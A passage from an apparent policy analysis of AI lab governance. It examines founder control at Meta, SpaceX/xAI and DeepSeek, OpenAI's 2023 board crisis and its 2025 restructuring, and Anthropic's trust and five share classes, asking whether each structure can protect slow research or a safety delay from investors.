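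There is no sign that shareholders asked Meta to shrink FAIR, its AI research lab. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes, funded Reality Labs through years of enormous losses but let FAIR, which cost much less, shrink when his priorities changed.

### Rockets and xAI

In 2013 Musk told SpaceX's employees that he didn't want the company to go public until it had a system for taking people to Mars, because he thought stock-market pressure would interfere. SpaceX had already survived three failed launches, and it first landed a booster from an orbital launch in December 2015, thirteen years after it was founded. This is good evidence that a determined founder can protect slow engineering. But the company went public in June 2026, well before it could take anyone to Mars.

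By then SpaceX was also an AI company, having bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies at the time of the deal. He had set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The lab began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024.

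SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave the lab a richer parent company, which could help it pursue long-term projects such as data centres in orbit. But people who had invested in a rocket company now also owned part of a lab that had reportedly spent about $1 billion a month more than it earned in 2025. SpaceX can now spend money on AI that might have gone towards reaching Mars, and shareholders other than Elon Musk can't prevent it.

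SpaceX hasn't reserved its chips for research, even though Musk has enough votes that investors can't remove him. The company rents computing power to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. Musk may have judged that xAI couldn't use the chips as profitably, but the rental income is tempting even for a founder with that much control.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in China in 2023, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that year that venture investors wanted products and a way to cash out quickly, which made it hard to raise money for research. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek instead. For almost three years DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy. It published many of its methods and let others download its models, including R1, released in January 2025, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time.

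In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the money was for the company's expensive AI development. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that the top outside backers were the technology group Tencent and the battery maker CATL. One of Jiang's sources says Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

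Five months later DeepSeek raised money again. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors' joint vehicle got 17.3% of the company at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. If Liang took no part in the second round, outsiders now own slightly less than a quarter of DeepSeek. Yicai Global adds that attention has turned to whether the company can deliver commercial results for its investors.

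Liang's wealth let him delay taking outside investment and then choose his terms. But if a successful hedge fund couldn't pay for frontier research on its own for more than three years, few other founders could.

### Relying on one person

Founder control may not keep the same person in charge. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman that compared 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others. Apart from these acquisitions, chief executives left at nearly the same rate, about 7% a year at dual-class companies and 7.6% at the rest. At 7% a year, a chief executive has a 48% chance of still being in the job after ten years, so a ten-year project has about an even chance of outlasting the person who approved it.

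A founder can give up an executive role and keep voting control, as Page and Brin did in 2019, but a new chief executive may have different priorities. A company can also depend less on one person by sharing control among several founders. Lichtenberg reports, for instance, that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control its single Class F share.

In the Oxford model of an AI race, teams take fewer precautions the more they mind losing to each other, so a founder's feelings about rivals also matter. A pension fund with shares in Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can profit whichever of them wins, but Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, probably minds a great deal who wins. Shifting power from investors to founders could therefore protect some slow projects and still make the race more intense.

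## OpenAI's nonprofit control under stress

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no owners, so neither investors nor founders could hold most of the votes. It described its research as "free from financial obligations" and planned to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Altman, Musk and other backers committed $1 billion, which would have suited slow research, but donors ended up giving only about $130 million. Musk, the biggest early donor, left the board in February 2018 and reduced his support. Many rival labs belonged to cloud companies and didn't have to pay market prices for servers (Fortune, 2019).

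### A cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company that could sell stakes to investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the nonprofit would get everything above the cap. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money. In TechCrunch's example, if a $10 million investment returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post.

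OpenAI (2019) told investors that its mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI had about 100 employees and thought it could create the most value by developing new technology instead of products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI.

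The cap reserved most of the returns from a gigantic success for the public, but it also made long shots less attractive to investors. Suppose a lab asks for $1 billion and can spend it on one of two projects. One has an even chance of returning $8 billion, and the other has a 2% chance of returning $500 billion. Without a cap, the long shot is worth more on average, $10 billion against $4 billion. With a cap of 100 times their investment, investors can get at most $100 billion from the long shot, so it's worth only $2 billion to them on average. The nonprofit would still prefer the long shot, but would need investors to fund it.

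Microsoft became the main investor, starting with $1 billion in 2019, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, its chair Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody had the formal power to overrule them, because the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors.

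Microsoft learned of Altman's removal moments before the announcement. It pressed privately for his return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission", as Fried and Reiter recount.

On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run OpenAI temporarily. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, the board's first interim chief executive.

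On 22 November the directors gave in and reinstated Altman. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded competing labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

The reason for the firing remains disputed. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, press reports described a fear that Altman was rushing products to market, but an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety.

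The directors could legally have refused to give in, but they would have been left with about 70 employees and with servers that Microsoft owned. The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them both jobs and compute. Many also had shares to sell, at a price that would have collapsed if the company did.

A board is unlikely to face a revolt like this over slow research, because few people would resign if it gave some chips to a ten-year project. The bigger danger is that the board neglects such research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a four-year effort, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to learn how to control AI far more capable than people. Both men left in May 2024, Leike complained that his team had struggled to get compute, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The nonprofit still fully controlled the company at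 the time, but there is no public sign that its new board tried to enforce the promise.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Investors also wanted OpenAI to remove the caps on their profits. According to Fried and Reiter, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the caps. The Information noted that this would also make an IPO possible.

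To restructure, OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October.

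Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the conversion, compares the result with the earlier structure and the abandoned plan:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, it manages the company | No | It appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
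| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion of stock | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

OpenAI never published all of the caps, so it is hard to judge whether 26% was a fair price for everything above them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

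The warrant gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, extra shares if OpenAI's share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. For slow research, though, the warrant is an unusually good incentive because it depends on the share price in 2040 rather than next quarter's earnings.

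### What the attorneys general obtained

The official terms are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Special Class N shares give the Foundation the right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote for directors.

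On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see everything its directors receive.

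These rules do little for slow research unless it concerns safety, because on other matters the directors can still weigh profit against the mission as they like. A less noticed condition that could help more requires the company to give the Foundation free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this right to support slow research that the company had dropped.

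But the Foundation's directors may not want to confront the company, because most of them also sit on its board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter was one. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed another, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

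OpenAI hasn't published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's full powers. By default, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop a release. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months if holders of two thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

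Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024 to reverse OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. He had contributed $38 million in the early years and accused Altman and Brockman of moving towards moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019.

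On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether the conversion was proper. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach of charitable trust, or whether Musk had hurt his own case by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival. Schrager, a legal reporter, describes an expert witness who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, more than the company had raised in its March funding round.

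Other early donors would probably miss the same deadline, and members of the public can't sue, so the attorneys general are the main people who could still challenge OpenAI's conduct as a charity. They agreed not to object to the restructuring but did not declare it proper, and California's memorandum reserves all of its attorney general's rights.

### A delayed listing

On 8 June, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing because it expected the news to leak, according to ABC News. OpenAI said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" but did not specify them. They could include an expensive research project with no early results or a risky acquisition.

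OpenAI still faces pressure from investors as a private company. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then lowered its targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The fundraising was still open on 1 December, with the IPO expected in the first half of 2027. A private company that needs this much money depends on a few large investors. Unlike people who buy a few shares on the stock market, these investors can demand changes in return for their money, as SoftBank did with the profit caps.

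### What OpenAI's history predicts for its IPO

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's guardians failed in 2023 because they nearly wiped out the investors and then saw prominent safety-minded researchers leave while Altman stayed. This criticism is weaker if the review was right that the directors acted because they couldn't trust Altman. The departures would then be a bad consequence of their decision, but wouldn't defeat its purpose.

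Even so, Fried and Reiter expect little trouble soon. OpenAI presumably chose its new directors partly because they would behave differently. Slowing OpenAI down would also achieve less now that rivals have caught up, and if it abandoned a project, its engineers could continue it elsewhere. But Fried and Reiter think the risk will grow over the decades as directors and politics change. If they're right, OpenAI's shares should sell at a discount because its investors have no kill switch.

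So far there's little sign of such a discount. In November private investors valued OpenAI at about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, compared with about 22 times for Anthropic at its IPO. OpenAI's more conservative revenue figures make its multiple look higher, and investors may also expect more growth from it.

Other people think the directors were right to act but lacked leverage. Lack of leverage explains the events of 2023 better, since the directors lost even though nobody could overrule them. Critics of the new structure expect this weakness to continue. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board was surely trying to impose them when it fired Altman, but he was reinstated in less than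 a week.

On this reading, the Foundation will keep its powers after an IPO but won't use them to block a very profitable product. Employees would see any dispute lower the share price within minutes. However, the Foundation is in a stronger position than the board was in 2023 in one respect, because OpenAI can now use several cloud providers and no single partner could paralyse it as easily as Microsoft could have then.

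The attorneys general may be the real safeguard. In 2025 they kept the nonprofit in control after OpenAI had proposed to end its control, and they had no reason to fear a staff walkout. But they had unusual leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement. From now on they may have to go to court, and Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively.

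If the regulators are the real safeguard, OpenAI will probably go public with the Foundation's powers intact, and any conflict will probably come when OpenAI tries to change them. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights, but not before an ordinary sale of shares.

The lack of leverage best explains 2023 and the regulators' power best explains 2025, so both readings may be right. A few quiet years after the IPO would fit all three readings. A better test would be whether the safety committee ever stops a lucrative release and OpenAI's employees and partners accept the decision.

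An IPO could also help long-term research more directly, by letting the Foundation sell shares easily. If the Foundation bought no stock in the two funding rounds of 2026, its 26% stake has shrunk to about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion at the November valuation. Selling a tenth of that would raise about $27 billion, three times the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation needs only one Class N share to keep its majority in elections for directors, so it could sell without giving up control. It has already promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI's other shareholders couldn't cancel research that the Foundation paid for with its own money.

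## Anthropic's trust and share classes after its listing

Anthropic has separated control from ownership more completely than OpenAI has. Its two most powerful shares, one for the trust and one for the founders, carry no claim on the company's profits.

### Five classes of stock

In its S-1, Anthropic calls its structure "novel". It has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
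|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own, the Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
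| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes. The Class F share carries the other 50.1% however much stock the company issues, whereas ordinary ten-vote shares lose voting power as new stock is issued. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

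Class N shares let suppliers invest without gaining a say in ordinary shareholder votes. The shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon also caps its stake at 12%. Anthropic put about 847 million Class N shares (5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price) into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable giving. Because these shares carry no ordinary votes, the gift diluted shareholders' economic stakes without reducing the founders' control.

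The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 9% of the company between them, which brings their share of the votes to at least 54%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the seven with less than 2% of the company but still a majority of the votes. Together they would then bear less than two cents of every dollar Anthropic wasted, compared with about 13 cents for Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. However, each founder's remaining shares would be worth about $4 billion at the IPO price, so they would still care about the share price.

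Shareholders can sometimes keep the votes on stock they give away. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan by September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Those shareholders were about to make a great deal of money from the listing, which gave them little reason to oppose the plan.

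### How seven founders cast one vote

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the Founder LLC: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who also helped start the company, isn't a member. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

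A majority of the members decides how to cast the Class F vote. If there is no majority, the vote generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, then 60% of the founders' Class F votes also count in favour and the proposal passes. Public shareholders, who normally can't decide anything, would then have decided the outcome, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

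The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Until then, control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. When three remain, any two of them can cast 50.1% of the votes.

This sunset clause has no date, and it could take a long time to apply. Chief executives of the dual-class companies in the earlier comparison left at about 7% a year. If each founder left at that rate, independently of the others, any one of them would have a 48% chance of still being there after ten years. The chance that at least three were still there would be 75% after ten years and about 21% after twenty. But founders who have worked together this long might leave together, perhaps after a quarrel, and the arrangement would then end much sooner.

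KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of the directors each year. The trust will still elect the majority, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### The trustees and their directors

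The trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors. Morley and colleagues explain that that number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts do.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026), and trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Lichtenberg described the trust in October, it had four members and an empty seat:

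- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January but was no longer one by October. At least nine people have held the five seats in about three years. At this rate, a ten-year research project would need the support of several successive groups of trustees.

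Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the trust in 2024, and none of the four current trustees became known for work in the field. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That may suit a listed company, whose trustees mostly have to choose good directors, but it's a weakness if they ever have to judge an alarming test result themselves.

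The trust's majority on the board is also less solid than it sounds. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the board in early October looked like this:

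| Who elected them | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and an empty seat |
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |

The trust had the right to choose four directors but had chosen only three of the six then on the board. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust could have lost a vote because it had not chosen a fourth.

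The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' Class F share elects the other three. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) finds that one of the trust's seats carries additional approval requirements under the charter Anthropic proposed for its listing. If these give somebody else a say over that seat, the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors by itself.

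The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies don't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, on that committee. She now helps pick the directors who will supervise her.

### What became of the kill switch

Until November 2025, the failsafe that Morley and colleagues described in 2023 offered two ways to change the trust without its consent. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. The other required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

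Uncertainty about such terms worried outsiders from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

In early October, loops found no override in Anthropic's charter. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which the company hadn't published. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 less than three weeks later.

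Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which has no other obvious use. But he doesn't give a threshold, and the cover of the S-1 describes the employees' votes only as covering "certain limited matters". It's unclear how many employees would have to side with the founders, or whether the two groups could abolish the trust or only reverse a particular decision.

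If Mowshowitz is right, the investor kill switch now belongs to founders and employees. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of all votes, so they can't reach a supermajority of the total without the founders. They could act alone only if the rules excluded the Class F share from the count.

This changes whom the switch protects. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have a switch in case guardians sacrificed too much profit. Founders and employees would have a reason to use it if the trustees blocked work they believed in, but not if they agreed with the trustees that Anthropic should earn less. Investors have lost much of their protection against such an agreement, so a slow research project that the founders want is safer.

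### A delay that shareholders oppose

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would increase its revenue by 25%, or about $17 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Tests give worrying but ambiguous results, and management wants to spend a year investigating them. Public shareholders want the model released now.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on risk assessments and release plans. In its S-1, the company also warns investors that such assessments may lead it to delay or withhold a model, as Sharma notes.

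The board could order a release or replace the chief executive, but public shareholders can't elect any directors unless the founders are deadlocked, and even then they would fill only the seats that the trust doesn't. If four founders came to oppose the delay, they could use the Class F share to replace the three directors it elects, but they would still need a vote from one of the trust's directors to end the delay.

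Shareholders with at least $2 million worth of stock could sue the directors for neglecting profit. They would probably lose, because a public benefit corporation's directors have wide freedom to put a safety problem first.

Suing to enforce the trust's terms is much harder. Sharma reports that shareholders need 10% of the voting power, not counting the Class F share or the trustees' shares, and must have held it for at least a year and keep it until the case ends. Buying that much would cost more than $20 billion at the IPO price, and somebody who did so on the first day of trading couldn't sue until November 2027. In this example, shareholders would have no grounds to sue, because a delay doesn't break the trust's terms.

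Investors' remaining option is to sell their shares, which would make employees poorer but wouldn't take any cash from the company. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private sale. With the cash, investments and credit it already had, it would have about $264 billion available. Losing $17 billion of revenue would be painful, but Anthropic could afford it, even with $70.7 billion of compute bills due in the first year.

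Partners could apply more pressure than the public. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, although only $10 billion of conditional money remained after the listing. Sharma suggests that boards work out before a launch how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and executive pay. A company that could not withstand such a delay would have little practical power to pause.

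A decision to give chips to a ten-year research project would follow the same process, without even a risk assessment. As long as management wants the project and the board doesn't object, public shareholders can do little except sell their shares. But the structure doesn't oblige anyone to defend the project if management loses interest.

### A release that the trust opposes

If management wanted to release a model it thought was safe enough, but the trustees wanted to wait a year, public shareholders would probably side with management.

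The trustees usually can't veto a release. As Popular AI points out, under the S-1 the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The Wall Street Journal article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. However, the trust exercises this power mostly through the board.

One important exception applies if Anthropic's risk report relies heavily on the argument that its new model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the report, so the trustees could block the release by refusing. This argument is the excuse that a lab in a race is most likely to use. However, the approval requirement comes from the company's own policy, which is easier to rewrite than its charter.

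In other cases, the trustees would first have to persuade the directors they had chosen. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan owe their duties to the company and its public purpose, and don't take orders from the trust. If they backed the release, the trustees could remove them and elect people who opposed it. Four directors who agreed with the trustees would be a majority of the seven-member board, and could stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. The trust could lose that majority if a seat were empty or if the fourth director needed somebody else's approval.

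Speed would be a problem too. Finding new directors for a $1.5 trillion company might take weeks, while management can release a model in an afternoon. The trust is entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but "loops" doesn't list an ordinary release among them.

The founders couldn't use the Class F share to vote out the trust's directors. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, they could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. If they thought the trustees had exceeded their powers, they could also sue, because the Founder LLC has its own right to enforce the trust agreement, as do the company and the trustees. Most public shareholders could again only sell their shares, or hold them and hope the founders won.

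The outcome would probably depend on the employees. At OpenAI in 2023, employees overruled the board by threatening to leave, although they had no formal vote. Anthropic's Class E could make such a revolt more orderly, and perhaps harder, since founders would need to win a vote instead of collecting signatures in a crisis. Many employees joined because they cared about safety, and they might support the trustees. But many also own stock that they can now sell, and they could still threaten to resign if they lost the vote.

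### Defenders and critics

Anthropic defends founder control mainly by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase from the filing that Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprints from Reuters. Popular AI says the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but worries that it leaves decisions about safety and access to a very small group.

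Other critics worry more about what the company has promised than about who has the votes. The experts Ortutay interviewed for the Associated Press said the filing gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. That vagueness could help long-term research, because management can defend a ten-year project without showing a result, but it would also let management cancel the project without breaking a promise.

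Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. If she's right, founders could damage the mission without deciding to abandon it. She also wondered whether Anthropic would loosen its safeguards to compete with less restricted Chinese models. Past cases are of little help because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and aren't building anything comparable.

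Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*). For example, Sharma wants companies to state who can pause a release and who can override the pause, record the reasons for any override before the release, and set penalties for managers who ignore the rules. Anthropic already has some of this, but Sharma still asks how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. The second example shows why resolving such a disagreement matters.

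Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed the S-1 in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast interview about what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. He had argued earlier that outsiders who police a board need both power and a reason to use it. Anthropic's trustees have the power, at least on paper, because they can replace directors. Their reason to use it is weaker, because they gain nothing financially from doing the job well, and busy, prominent people would find it easy to avoid a fight with founders who know far more about the technology.

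The structure has not been tested in a public conflict. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who gets to say no when safety and profit conflict, and Anthropic's documents contain only part of the answer. The lack of a visible dispute since 2023 could mean that the trustees agree with management, influence it privately, or rarely challenge it. Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about two decades, so a few years without a public dispute at Anthropic would be little evidence of how the trust would behave in a serious one.

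## How close the race is and whether rivals can slow down together

Anthropic can hold a model back only for as long as it can tolerate rivals catching up, no matter who wins the argument inside the company. In late 2026, that was probably a few months.

### How far apart the labs are

In mid-November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The order may not last. Google's Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI less than a year earlier, and Anthropic lost ground to an earlier Astra in the third quarter of 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

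Outside measurements mostly cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't recall these models, so they would stay in use even if every lab stopped work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

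The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared hacking ability and found a gap about twice as long as Raschka's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Their task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so that lead represented about 4.4 months of progress. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued.

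All three compare models that companies have released, so they leave out anything stronger that a lab keeps to itself.

A company with a three-month lead can spend up to three months on safety tests or tighter security and still be level with its nearest rival, but doing so uses up the lead. Three months is enough for a careful release but not for a ten-year project. Waiting also gives up more progress than it used to. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, stopping that work for six weeks loses as much progress as twelve weeks once did.

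### Four calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic called for AI companies to have an option to pause that others could verify. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee petition from the following month, lists 1,171 signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately ...", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

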